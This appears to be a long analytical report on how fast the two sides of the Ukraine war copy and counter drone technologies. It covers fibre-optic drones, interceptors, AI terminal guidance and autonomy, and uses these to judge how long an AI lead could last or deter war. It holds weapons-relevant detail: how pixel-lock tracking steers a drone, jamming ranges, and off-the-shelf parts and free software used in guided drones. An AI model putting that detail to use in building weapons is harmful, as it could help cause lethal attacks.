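| Control frequencies from 300 to 1,200 MHz | Unclear, 2024–25 | More jammers | Incomplete in mid-2026 | Parts and software |
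| Fibre-optic cable | Russia, by March 2024 | Ukrainian copy | A week for a copy, nine months for a combat drone | Parts |
| Fibre-optic cable | Russia, by March 2024 | Nets, shotguns, cable cutters | Nets in about a year, no dependable defence by late 2026 | Tactics and parts |

### A week to copy, a year to catch up

The copy that took one week did little to help Ukrainian troops. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, dates Ukraine's first combat drone of this kind to December 2024, nine months after Beskrestnov's report. In March 2025 a leading Ukrainian drone commander estimated that one unit in ten was using such drones effectively. Sutea thinks the contest was no longer one-sided by mid-2025, but in January 2026 Ukraine's commander-in-chief said his forces were only catching up.

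The length of Russia's advantage depends on when Ukraine is considered to have caught up. Measured from Beskrestnov's report, the copying lag is about a quarter of a month, and Russia took about 5 months to reach large-scale use. If Ukraine's fielding time ended with its first combat drone, fielding took 9 months and the window of advantage was ¼ + 9 − 5, or about 4 months. If it ended in mid-2025, fielding took 15 months and the window was about 10 months. If Ukraine had still not caught up in January 2026, Russia's advantage had lasted at least 17 months.

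Part of the delay arose because Kyiv at first saw no need for these drones, according to CEPA. The rest came from the difficulty of manufacturing them. Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) describes winding the spool as the hardest step, because uneven or overtight winding ruins the fibre. Russia bought ready-wound spools from China, while Ukrainian companies built their own winding machines and worked out their own methods. Even a brief power cut could spoil a batch. A full spool weighs more than a kilogram, so engineers also had to rebalance the drones that carried it. Gilli and Gilli found the same kind of practical knowledge hard to copy in stealth aircraft, though here it took a year or two to acquire instead of decades.

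Fibre supply was another limit. Russia bought 10.5 per cent of the world's output in 2025, up from no more than 1 per cent in earlier years, according to an analyst quoted in The Insider's *Russian imports of optical fiber used to control drones jumped tenfold*. The Chinese price of one common type rose from 16 to 40 yuan per kilometre in about a year. Ukraine makes no fibre and has to buy it at world market prices.

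Ukrainian production eventually grew very quickly. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year's fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026) reports that the armed forces received 374,000 fibre-optic drones through central contracts in 2025 and over 92 per cent as many again by April 2026. Monthly deliveries thus rose from 31,000 to at least 86,000. In January these drones were at most 15 per cent of all drones along the front. Vivdych's *20% to 70%* (2026) reports that by September they were 70 per cent of those the National Guard used, although the National Guard may not be typical of the whole army.

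Russia's advantage ended because Ukraine copied the fibre-optic drone, and neither side has found a good defence against it. Soldiers shoot at the drones with shotguns and hang tunnels of netting over roads, but some pilots fly in underneath the nets. Interceptor teams use other drones to hunt the fibre-optic ones. By autumn 2026 Ukraine was also using a fence-like device that catches and cuts the cable, according to Chapple's *'Smart Barbed Wire'*. The U.S. Army's *Fiber Optic Drones* says that methods of detecting and defeating the drones have not been very successful.

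Meanwhile, the drones' typical range rose from about 10 kilometres in spring 2025 to between 15 and 25 in January 2026, and some models now reach 40 or more. In November 2026 Russia stepped up its use of fixed-wing Molniya drones controlled through fibre-optic cable, according to NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026).

### What the published cycle times count

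More than two years without a dependable counter is hard to reconcile with the usual description of the drone war as a cycle of weeks. Published estimates of that cycle measure different things, and nearly all are judgements by people close to the war.

The shortest estimate comes from Samuel Bendett, a drone analyst at the research organisation CNA, who concluded in summer 2025 that the two sides were developing new drones and defences every two weeks to three months. David Axe quotes him in an article for CEPA, along with the war correspondent David Kirichenko, who thought a few months was typical. Air Commodore Blythe Crawford of the Royal Air Force said at a 2023 conference on electronic warfare, covered in Breaking Defense's *'They're also learning'* (2023), that a developer had eight weeks between one version of its equipment and the next. A Ukrainian officer there expected every drone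 he showed to be obsolete within two months.

Defense.info's *Russian Learning from Ukrainian Drone Warfare* (2025) states that Russian changes follow Ukrainian innovations by three to six months.

| Source | Estimate | What counts as one cycle | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bendett, in CEPA | 2 weeks to 3 months | Developing a new drone or defence | Analyst's survey of both sides |
| Kirichenko, in CEPA | Usually a few months, sometimes weeks | An adaptation and its countermeasure | Correspondent's judgement |
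| Crawford, in Breaking Defense | 8 weeks | Time between two versions of one side's equipment | Officer's judgement |
| Defense.info | 3 to 6 months | Russian response to a Ukrainian innovation | Unsigned article, no method given |
| Schwennesen and colleagues | 6 months on average | Turning experience at the front into a better design | Visits to Ukraine and a cited source |

Crawford's eight weeks is the time between new versions, not the time the enemy takes to defeat one. An engineer may release a new version while the old one still works. Bendett's range probably mixes small changes with large ones. Kirichenko's example of a fast change is switching frequency, which needs no new factory and may need no new parts.

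The three-to-six-month figure is the only one that directly describes how quickly one side responds to the other, but it is the least reliable. The same article claims that Russia had cut its response time to two or three days by 2024–25, and does not explain how both figures can be right. It also says Russia was consistently one cycle behind, although Russia was ahead with fibre-optic drones.

One example with known dates supports a figure of two to three months. In October 2025 Russian vehicles began advancing under thick fog, which blinded the ordinary cameras on most Ukrainian drones. Ukraine fitted thermal cameras to many of its drones. Axe reports that Russian gains peaked at about 27 square miles a day at the start of December and fell to four by the end of the year. The cameras probably helped, but so did heavy Russian losses and changes in the weather, perhaps, and the figures don't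 show how much of the decline was due to each.

A reasonable estimate is therefore a few weeks for changes to settings, software and tactics, and a few months for new parts. These estimates exclude cases where a countermeasure never arrives, which practitioners are less likely to count because no cycle was completed.

### Shahed drones and interceptors

The contest over long-range drones has moved more slowly, and interception rates make it easier to follow. Russia began attacking Ukrainian cities and power stations with Iranian-designed Shahed drones in late 2022. These are large, slow, propeller-driven aircraft that fly to a target and explode. Ukraine responded with jamming and mobile teams of gunners. *Russian Drone Warfare* (Black, 2025) reports that Russia built its own factories, which cut the cost of a drone from about $200,000 to $35,000, flew the drones higher, and mixed them with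 cheap decoys.

Kyiv Dialogue's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol. XI* reports that Ukraine's interception rate for long-range drones fell from 98 per cent in February 2025 to a low of 80 per cent that October. In a 2025 article for the Modern War Institute, Mykhailo Lopatin and two colleagues called any advantage against these drones "fleeting and fragile". They blamed Ukraine's lack of a system for turning inventions into a complete defence. For example, Ukraine had prioritised interceptor drones but was critically short of the radars that guide them.

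Ukraine's use of drones to intercept other drones went from first success to mass use in roughly two years. Ukrainian soldiers first brought down a fixed-wing drone with an FPV drone in February 2024. Ukraine produced 100,000 interceptors in 2025, and early in 2026 its forces were receiving about 1,500 a day. By May 2026, Ukraine was stopping 92 per cent of Shahed-type drones. An interceptor drone costs $1,000 to $5,000, while an air-defence missile can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

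Russia next responded with a jet-powered Shahed, which flies too fast for most interceptors. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that Russia launched about 350 in June 2026 and 1,500 in July, and criticises Ukraine's leaders for not preparing. They had been warned at least seven months before these large-scale launches, when Black cited reports in November 2025 that Russia was producing a jet version.

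| Period | Jet-powered drones stopped | Other long-range drones stopped |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | 55% | – |
| October 2026 | 66% | 89% |
| 22–28 November 2026 | 77% | 91% |
| Early December 2026 | 80% | 95–100% |

The October rates come from *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (Armed Forces of Ukraine, 2026), the November rates from *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026), and the rest from *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026). All are official Ukrainian figures, and Ukraine has reasons to present its defences favourably.

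The recovery was smaller than the table suggests, because Russia was also launching more jets. In September it launched 2,730, and about 1,230 got past the defences, or 290 a week. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) reports 2,688 jets intercepted in October. If that was 66 per cent of the total, Russia launched about 4,070 and nearly 1,400 got through, or more than 310 a week. In the last full week of November, 255 got through. Since September, Ukraine had halved the share that got through but reduced the weekly number by only about an eighth.

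Whether Ukraine has found a countermeasure to jet-powered drones therefore depends on the standard. Ukraine took about five months from July to reach an interception rate of 80 per cent against them, and the rate is still below the 92 per cent it had achieved against Shahed-type drones in May. Much of the improvement also comes from expensive older hardware. F-16 fighters account for 40 per cent of the jet-powered drones shot down, and Ukraine is short of missiles for the fighters. In late November a Ukrainian laser brought down a jet-powered drone for the first time (Heins, 2026, *Ukrainian combat laser intercepts Russian jet-powered drone for first time*). The history of interceptor drones suggests that this first success is a poor guide to when lasers will matter.

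### What carries over to AI

AI has played a small part in this cycle. Technicians use chatbots to help configure equipment, and some drones can finish an attack on their own after losing contact with the pilot. Manufacturers want fully autonomous interceptors, but a soldier who uses interceptors told Molloy that they were "not there yet".

The contest is still relevant to AI, because even a very capable AI system inherits the weaknesses of drones if it acts through them. A net can stop a drone however good its software is. When Ukraine improved the control link, Russia jammed the video link instead. An army facing a rival with a better AI model could similarly attack what the model depends on, for example by jamming communications with distant data centres or feeding its sensors false information.

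MILELRS is the closest parallel to an AI model because it was software that units could install on equipment they already had. Most of the other changes spread slowly because they needed physical parts. A new AI model can spread like MILELRS if the computers to run it are already in place. Otherwise, the supply of chips limits its use, as the supply of spools limited the use of fibre-optic drones.

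The drone war is much weaker evidence of how long a lead in frontier models will last. Russia and Ukraine could both buy similar motors, cameras and cable from China, whereas Chinese developers cannot freely buy the chips that American developers use. A drone is also built for a few tasks that an enemy can study, while a general-purpose model can help with many, including finding ways around countermeasures.

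### Whether rivals adapt this fast in peacetime

Russian and Ukrainian engineers work quickly because they learn within days what has failed, and because soldiers die when the engineers are slow. Armed forces at peace lack both that information and that urgency. Axe puts the American development cycle at three or four years, about 12 times as long as the one in Ukraine. Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn (2026), in *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*, report that the Pentagon had ordered 22,320 drones under a programme meant to speed up production but received fewer than 3,000.

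Molloy argues that the pace in Ukraine is a lasting change in how countries build military power rather than a temporary effect of the war. Her interviews are good evidence of how the war works, but they aren't enough to test that claim because they don't cover a comparable contest between rivals at peace. The retired Australian general Mick Ryan, writing for the Lowy Institute, argues more cautiously that armies need habits of learning before a war begins. Russia and Ukraine had both gone through military reforms before 2022.

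The objection is strong for countermeasures, because a weapon that stays secret until a war gives the enemy little to study, and peacetime tests are a poor substitute for use in combat. Schwennesen and colleagues report that American GPS-guided shells and rockets could not handle the jamming in Ukraine. Russian jammers were also overrated. A former US Air Force officer told the 2023 conference that they did very well on American test ranges with well-trained crews, but much worse at the front.

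The objection is much weaker for copying. Even in peacetime, Chinese developers have followed American models within months, because AI companies sell access to their models and compete for customers. An enemy could therefore start copying an AI advantage on the day of release but develop no serious countermeasures until the fighting starts. It might then need only weeks to find a countermeasure that requires no new parts.

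## Drones that steer themselves to the target: how Ukraine and Russia copied each other

Fibre-optic cable was one answer to jamming. Another was terminal guidance, AI software that steers a drone through the last stretch to its target. Ukraine and Russia seem to have been only months apart, largely because both could build it from free software and cheap commercial computers.

### How the software takes over

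The pilot flies towards the target as usual, picks it out on the video and flips a switch. A small computer on the drone then tracks the target in the camera image and steers towards it, even if the radio link fails. *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) explains this tracking, often called pixel lock. The computer stores a small patch of the image that shows the target. In each later frame, it scores every patch for how likely it is to show the same object, takes the highest-scoring one as the target's new position and corrects the flight path.

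A simple way to score a patch is its correlation with the stored one:

r = Σ_i (a_i − ā)(b_i − b̄) / √( Σ_i (a_i − ā)² · Σ_i (b_i − b̄)² )

Here a_i and b_i are the brightness of pixel i in the stored patch and the new one, and ā and b̄ are the averages. A perfect match scores 1, and a cloud that darkens the whole scene evenly doesn't change the score. But the target appears to grow and turn as the drone approaches, so the computer has to keep replacing the stored patch. If a replacement patch includes some background, the drone may start following the background.

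The camera limits how early the drone can lock on. Suppose the camera has a 90-degree view and an image 640 pixels wide. At 500 metres the image covers 1,000 metres from side to side, so a 7-metre tank takes up only four or five pixels. At 100 metres the tank takes up 22. Locking on from further away requires a sharper camera or a narrower view.

Pixel lock has existed in expensive weapons since the 1970s, but it has become cheaper. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study from a Washington think tank, describes a $50 to $100 module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law that contains a camera, a computer board and software. Another Ukrainian company, ZIR System, uses ArduPilot, a free autopilot program, and trained its software on publicly available images. Fitting ZIR's kit to a new type of drone still takes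 several weeks to a month. Auterion, an American start-up, has joined the Ukrainian company Vyriy Drone to mass-produce drones with Auterion's Skynode software, which also uses pixel lock.

Training images matter much less for following a target than for finding one. Software can follow a marked patch of an image without identifying what it shows, but it has to be trained on many labelled pictures of tanks to search for them.

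### Who had it first

Russia's Lancet is a loitering munition, a drone that circles until its crew has a target and then dives into it. A reconnaissance drone such as the Z-16, also made by ZALA Aero, finds the target and sends video to a ground station, where the crew chooses what to hit and passes the coordinates and pictures to the Lancet. In January 2026 a Lancet destroyed a German-made Gepard anti-aircraft gun in this way.

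The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) dates Russia's first use of image-based lock-on, in the Lancet-3, to mid to late 2023. In February 2024 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, said Ukraine would soon have an equivalent, and Ukrainian forces demonstrated such drones in March. By these dates, Ukraine took three to nine months to copy Russia.

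Both dates are uncertain. In footage from January 2024, a Lancet locked onto an armoured vehicle but swerved at the last moment into a pile of debris, so Russia may have had the function well before it worked reliably. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (April 2026) cites a Lancet operator who can switch on an aid called "Ira" for the final approach. But Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of a Lancet hitting a fast naval drone thought a person had steered it to the end.

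The first self-steering drone that Ukraine is well documented to have used in combat in quantity, rather than just demonstrated, is the Bumblebee, which was funded by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic 2026), an article in the US Army War College's journal *Parameters*, reports that Ukraine was using Bumblebees by early 2025 and had flown over 1,000 combat missions with them by that spring. If early 2025 is taken as the start of Ukrainian use, the lag is 13 to 20 months. The true lag is probably shorter, since Ukraine had begun buying 10,000 drones with AI features in 2024. Six months to a year is a reasonable estimate.

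Later steps are no easier to date, and Russia did not always lead.

| Capability | Russia | Ukraine | Gap | Confidence in the dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock-on in any attack drone | Lancet-3, mid to late 2023 | Demonstrated March 2024, in combat by early 2025 | 3 to 20 months, Russia first | Low: the Lancet's function was unreliable |
| Lock-on in cheap drones on a large scale | Molniya, by October 2025 | FPV drones, from 2025 | Under 10 months, Ukraine probably first | Low: neither side's start has an exact date |
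| Choosing a target without a pilot | V2U, May 2025 | Hornet, by May 2026 | Up to a year, Russia probably first | Low: autonomy is hard to confirm from outside |

In the second row, the Ukrainian entry comes from the military newsletter Trench Art and the Russian one from Kohanets's *Russian Molniya Drones Add Machine-Vision Tracking, Boosting Range and Overcoming Signal Loss*. The Molniya is a fixed-wing attack drone made of foam and plywood that volunteers first built in garages. The Hornet is an American-made drone that Ukraine uses far behind the front. The gap in the last row may be close to zero, because a Ukrainian start-up had also reported autonomous trial missions in late May 2025, within days of the first detailed Russian sightings.

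It is not clear how much of this was copying. Fedorov presented the Ukrainian system as an answer to the Lancet, and Russian technical intelligence took apart captured Bumblebees and praised their components. Ukrainian companies encrypt their software because, according to CSIS, an enemy can reproduce a drone's hardware within weeks. VGI-9, one of the most common guidance systems, also needs a PIN code before each mission. Encryption stops Russia from taking a particular program, but Russian engineers can still write their own with the same free tools.

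### The foreign parts in the V2U

The V2U, a Russian drone with a 3-kilogram warhead and a range of about 40 to 60 kilometres, shows how easy the parts are to get. Its computer is a $249 Jetson Orin module from the American company Nvidia, according to iHLS's *Ukrainian Intelligence Uncovers Use of Western Tech in Russian Attack UAV*. It reportedly runs YOLOv5, a freely available program that finds objects in images. Ukrainian military intelligence also found a Japanese Sony image sensor and an Irish relay. Most of the rest was Chinese, including the engine and the rangefinder, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (2025).

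In a larger count, CSIS examined records of 705 sensors, processors and memory chips from Russian drones and found that American companies had made over half and Chinese companies less than 9 per cent. Both findings can be true, despite the apparent contradiction, if China supplies most of the aircraft and American companies supply most of the electronics that could run AI. The CSIS count includes every processor that could in theory run AI software, so it does not show how many of the drones did.

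Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it does not sell Jetson Orin modules in Russia and would cut off any distributor that broke export controls (*Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*). That may not help much. Russia's newest guidance systems can run on a Raspberry Pi 4 hobbyist computer or a Chinese equivalent that costs about $100, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*. Export controls designed for data-centre chips have little effect on parts like these.

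### How much guidance improves the hit rate

The best-known estimates come from CSIS's 2025 study, in which guidance raises the success rate of drone attacks from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. They are based on interviews with Ukrainian soldiers, officials and manufacturers. Nobody counted launches with and without guidance under similar conditions.

The study calls this a three- to fourfold improvement, but its ranges imply a factor of 3.5 to 8. It also counts an attack as successful if the drone hits within a "reasonable radius", so a strike on a tank's thick front armour would presumably count even if the tank could still drive away.

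There is a more basic problem. Guidance can only help a drone that gets close enough to lock on, so

overall hit rate = share that reach the target area × hit rate after lock-on

If jamming and breakdowns stop 40 per cent of drones on the way, even perfect guidance cannot raise the overall hit rate above 60 per cent. The 70–80 per cent figure therefore probably covers only drones that had already reached the target area.

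Another Ukrainian manufacturer was much less enthusiastic. After almost two years of testing, he said in May 2025 that the technology was still "raw" and mediocre on short-range drones. He told the Institute for the Study of War's source that the cameras on FPV drones could not recognise a target at 500 metres, whereas CSIS put the average recognition range in combat at 1 kilometre. Different cameras may explain some of the gap, but several of CSIS's interviewees also sell guidance systems.

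Pilots' accounts support the claim that guidance helps. One told Reuters in November 2025 that he had hit what looked like a tank about 20 kilometres away and could not have reached it without guidance (The Gaze, *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*). Beginners gain more than skilled pilots, and they can learn to use the guided mode in a day or less. Highly skilled pilots already hit with 30 to 50 per cent of their drones, so a rate of 70 to 80 per cent would be at most a 2.7-fold improvement for them.

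Even a small gain in accuracy would justify the cost of a guidance module. Suppose a drone costs $500 and hits 15 per cent of the time, or $3,333 per hit. A $100 module pays for itself if it raises the hit rate above 18 per cent. Ukraine's decision to buy the modules is therefore weak evidence that their hit rate is close to 75 per cent. Small Wars Journal (2026) warns that the data on ordinary FPV drones are also fragmentary, so the hit rate without the module is uncertain too.

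The Lancet figures look more precise, but they may overstate the hit rate. Ruzic cites about 2,800 strikes up to mid-2024 and a Russian claim that 77.7 per cent of them hit. The count comes from open-source trackers, which rely on public information, and misses are less likely to become public. If a hit were five times as likely as a miss to be recorded, a true hit rate of 41 per cent would appear as 77.7 per cent.

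The figure also doesn't measure what AI added. Much of the record predates the lock-on function, and a crew could steer the drone all the way to the target without it. The strike data may still show that a $30,000 weapon can destroy equipment worth millions. Ruzic uses the Lancet to argue that sanctions and scarcity pushed Russia into faster and cheaper innovation.

### What defeats a guided drone

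Portable jammers protect a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres. A drone flying at 25 metres a second crosses 300 metres in 12 seconds, and pixel lock is good enough to guide it for that long. But Russia also placed jammers along the front line, well ahead of the likely targets. A drone that loses its link 5 kilometres from its target has to fly alone for more than three minutes, and its pilot has not yet found anything to lock onto.

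VGI-9 partly solves this with a cruise mode that holds height, speed and direction until the drone has passed through the jamming. If the link does not return, the drone needs software that can navigate and recognise targets by itself. Jamming therefore led both sides to put more AI on their drones.

Other defences obstruct the camera's view or present it with false targets. Fog, rain, snow and darkness make tracking worse, and smoke should do the same to an ordinary camera. Thermal cameras help at night but raise the price. Both armies use inflatable tanks, false artillery positions and camouflage. A decoy has to fool the pilot when a drone uses pixel lock, because the software follows whatever the pilot marks, but it only has to fool the software when the drone recognises targets automatically. CSIS reports that AI can detect some decoys that people miss, but that developers have to keep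 retraining it as the enemy changes its disguises.

Nets and metal cages may work better against simple guidance software than against a good pilot, because a pilot can look for a gap while the software flies straight at the marked point.

None of these countermeasures has ended the advantage of terminal guidance the way jamming ended that of simple radio-controlled drones. More than two years after the Lancet first locked on to a target, neither side had a dependable defence against such guidance. Copying ended the leading side's advantage before any effective countermeasure appeared, as it did with fibre-optic drones.

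### What is harder to copy

Ukraine's data is its most plausible source of a longer-lasting advantage. Its Delta system collects reports and video from drones, satellites, cameras and scouts, and an AI tool called Avengers picks out targets in the video. In mid-2025 Russia had no comparable network and was still drafting a concept for one. Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* indicates the size of the collection, which includes millions of labelled frames.

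On 12 March 2026 Fedorov, by then defence minister, announced that Ukraine would let its allies use this data to train drone software (Reuters, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models*, 2026). *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* (Steckler and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that the data gives Ukraine diplomatic leverage because no ally has anything like it.

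The data give less of an advantage in pixel lock, which can work without them, and more once drones search for their own targets. A steady supply probably matters more than the size of the archive, because old pictures do not show new camouflage. Russia also has data to work with. ZALA appears to have retrained the Lancet's software on larger collections that cover Western as well as Ukrainian equipment, and it can develop its software through civilian work such as inspecting energy infrastructure.

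Russia took longer than Ukraine to connect its engineers with its troops, but it has largely done so. Ukrainian developers work close to the front and send out software updates during the fighting. Russian volunteers built similar links after 2022, and the defence ministry drew on their methods when it set up Rubicon, a combined drone unit and training centre, in August 2024. In 2025 the Institute for the Study of War expected tighter state control to slow Russian innovation. The Molniya drone is a counterexample, since the state paid for mass production after it had proved effective in combat.

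A lead in software is most often wasted at the production stage. Ukraine built 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about one in 200 of the drones it built that year. By October 2026, dozens of Ukrainian units were using The Fourth Law's autonomous drone, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). Russia launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones in September 2025, compared with 400 Lancets. CSIS reports that every mass-produced version of the Molniya now has basic AI guidance.

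Early ideas and official contracts did not guarantee success. The Russian company Kronshtadt had promoted drone swarms since 2021, but there is no public evidence that it ever fielded one, and by August 2025 observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy.

### How autonomous the drones are in late 2026

In most guided drones, a person chooses the target and the software only finishes the attack. A smaller group can apparently search an area and select targets without a person. The V2U is the best-documented Russian example. The Hornet can also select a target without a connection, according to an Institute for the Study of War analyst quoted in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*.

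The best evidence that Russia's V2U drone can steer itself is that the ones Ukraine intercepted in October and November 2025 had no communication equipment, so nobody could have been steering them. Those intercepted in June and July had a modem for the mobile phone network. The missing equipment does not prove that the drones can tell a tank from a tractor. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* states that the computer could identify targets if its developers had trained the models well.

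The evidence for swarming is weaker. CSIS describes seven V2Us that left their planned route in May 2025, circled over a group of vehicles and civilians, and then attacked. It treats this as the drones' own decision, but V2Us still carried modems a month later, so an operator could have redirected them. Coloured markings on the wings may help the drones recognise each other, though CSIS says this is an inference.

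Autonomous attack has since spread to cheaper aircraft. In July 2026 Beskrestnov, the Ukrainian radio specialist, reported a Molniya carrying only a camera and the V2U's computer set-up (TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian Molniya drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin*). On 6 July a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. An experimental AI system had guided it entirely, according to a *New York Times* investigation summarised in Meduza's *NYT* (2026).

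On 2 December Russia struck Kyiv with drones that used autonomous guidance. A Ukrainian analyst cited by Kryzhanivska thinks Russia is flying jet-powered drones over the city in daylight to calibrate their optical guidance, and checking the results in videos residents post online. If he is right, Russia is building up a collection of combat images, and Ukraine's lead in data may not last much longer than its lead in software did.

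## Whether a short-lived advantage can deter an attack

An advantage that lasts a few months can win a battle, but Amodei and Anthropic also expect a lead in AI to stop wars from starting. That is harder because a deterrent has to work every day that an opponent might decide to attack, rather than only when its owner chooses to use it.

### What a potential attacker has to believe

There are two main ways to deter an attack. Deterrence by denial makes the attack look unlikely to succeed. Deterrence by punishment threatens to harm the attacker in return, such as by nuclear retaliation. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a joint collection from Perry World House and the think tank RAND, Karl Mueller adds a third, which is to make peace more attractive, for example by sharing technology.

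Suppose that an opponent attacks if

p × B − K > S

where p is its chance of success, B is what success would be worth, K is the expected cost of the fighting and of any retaliation, and S is the value of leaving things as they are. Denial lowers p, punishment raises K, and Mueller's inducements raise S. To take made-up numbers, let B be 100, K 40 and S zero. An opponent with a 70 per cent chance of success expects to gain 30 by attacking. If the defender's new technology halves that chance to 35 per cent, the opponent expects to lose 5 and does not attack.

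Deterrence depends on the opponent's own estimates, so an advantage that it doesn't know about or doesn't believe in has no effect on its decision. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) adds a condition from the leading Cold War deterrence theorist Thomas Schelling, which is that the opponent must also believe it will escape punishment if it holds back.

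The political scientist John Mearsheimer applied this to large non-nuclear wars in *Conventional Deterrence*, a book from the early 1980s. He explains in *Origins of the War In Ukraine* (2026) that an attacker can choose among three strategies. A blitzkrieg aims for a quick, decisive victory, and an attrition strategy for a slow one. With a limited-aims strategy, the attacker seizes some territory and then defends it. He argues that governments attack when they think a blitzkrieg will work and hold back when they expect attrition. Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 expecting to win quickly, and he thinks it would not have invaded if it had foreseen a long war.

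Limited attacks usually look unattractive too, because they tend to turn into wars of attrition. Mearsheimer's exceptions are Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 and Egypt's on Israel in 1973. He argues that in both cases the political pressure to fight was so strong that the attacking government accepted poor military odds.

If Mearsheimer is right, a defender's advantage can deter an attack without lasting for a whole war, as long as it convinces the opponent that the opening offensive will stall. Germany defeated France in about six weeks in 1940, so an advantage that lasted two or three months from the start of fighting could have covered the whole campaign. Michael Gerson, an analyst at the Center for Naval Analyses, similarly sees preventing an attacker from winning before American forces arrive as central to modern conventional deterrence. Even if the attacker finds a countermeasure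 within weeks, the defender may by then have forced it into the long war it wanted to avoid.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is a disputed test of the theory. The usual view is that Russia expected a quick victory. Mearsheimer thinks Russia had limited aims, because it invaded with at most 190,000 troops and offered to negotiate the next day. Russia's immediate drive on Kyiv is hard to reconcile with his view. Better evidence of Ukraine's strength might have deterred Russia if it expected to win quickly, but a Ukrainian lead in technology might have made little difference if Russia felt compelled to fight, as Mearsheimer argues.

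In the interview *Conventional Deterrence*, Mearsheimer (2018) said he did not expect AI or autonomous weapons to make deterrence more or less likely to work. He also said that how armies use their weapons is crucial, which is close to Scharre's view. He was speaking before large language models had any military use, but his theory does not depend on which technology makes a quick victory look possible.

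### Waiting for the advantage to pass

An opponent that expects an advantage to disappear in three months can wait and attack in the fourth, in which case the advantage would only have delayed the war.

Germany's attack on France in 1940 shows that a determined government can use a delay to find a way round whatever is deterring it. According to Mearsheimer, Hitler wanted to attack soon after Poland fell in 1939, but his generals stopped him because they were not confident of winning. By May 1940 Germany had a plan that promised a quick victory, and it attacked. The French and British armies, rather than a new technology, had been the obstacle. Mearsheimer expected China to behave similarly over Taiwan because it is deeply committed to ending the island's independence.

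However, a delay can still prevent a war if the opportunity disappears in the meantime. The defender might bring in reinforcements, or the opponent might get a new leader. As an illustration, suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each month that something of this kind permanently removes the opportunity to attack. The chance that it has gone after W months is

1 − 0.98^W

which is 6 per cent after 3 months, 22 per cent after 12 and 38 per cent after 24. The 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for would therefore be worth much more than the three months by which Chinese models may now trail in coding. After 34 years, the length of the American lead in stealth aircraft, the chance is over 99.9 per cent. The Soviet Union, which stealth aircraft were meant to deter, dissolved eight years into that lead.

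Waiting is also harder if the opponent can't tell when the advantage will end. A Chinese developer can compare its model with a released American one, but not with one that an American company keeps for internal or government use. The opponent may have to start preparing months before it knows whether the advantage has ended. These difficulties help the defender only if the opponent knows the advantage exists, so the defender often has to show it.

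### Showing an advantage or hiding it

Some weapons depend on secrecy. A cyberattack may fail once the enemy knows which flaw it exploits, whereas a tank still works if the enemy knows its design. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, explain why weapons that depend on secrecy are hard to use for deterrence. If a government hides such a capability, the opponent has no reason to fear it. If the government claims to have it, the opponent may not believe the claim. Demonstrating it is more convincing but helps the opponent find a countermeasure.

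The main historical example is the US Navy's tracking of Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. The Navy was very good at this in the 1960s and kept its ability secret so that the Soviet Union would not develop countermeasures. A spy ring then revealed the secret, and the United States lost much of the capability and needed years to recover part of it.

*Conceal or Reveal* (Green and Long, 2019) argues that a long peacetime rivalry gives governments more reason to reveal secret capabilities, because doing so can bring political gains. Whether they reveal a capability depends on whether it is unique and how well the opponent can respond. In 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, the United States released intercepted Soviet air-defence communications to expose Moscow's lies. It had other ways to listen, and changing procedures would have been expensive for the Soviet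 Union. But the United States apparently hid a programme for disrupting Soviet command networks, because the Soviet Union could have repaired the weaknesses it relied on fairly easily.

Cyberweapons are usually closer to the second case. Max Smeets, in *A Matter of Time* (2018), argues that their ability to cause harm is unusually temporary, though how long it lasts depends on the flaw, the attacker and the defender. They are not always single-use, because the attacker can reuse a weapon until the victim blocks it. *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* points out that the victim must first detect the attack, find the flaw, analyse the weapon, and then write and install a patch. Smeets also argues that short lives favour great powers, presumably because they have the resources to keep replacing weapons that stop working.

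A government can sometimes escape the dilemma by showing what a capability does and hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union learn that stealth aircraft were a real threat while apparently feeding it false technical information. In 1988 the CIA assessed that Soviet knowledge of stealth might be helping to focus research on countermeasures, but it found no evidence of a working one. Robert Work later summarized the Pentagon's policy: "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage." In *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's work, Holmes (2020) recommends the same compromise and adds that forces may use a very secret weapon badly because they can't practise with it realistically.

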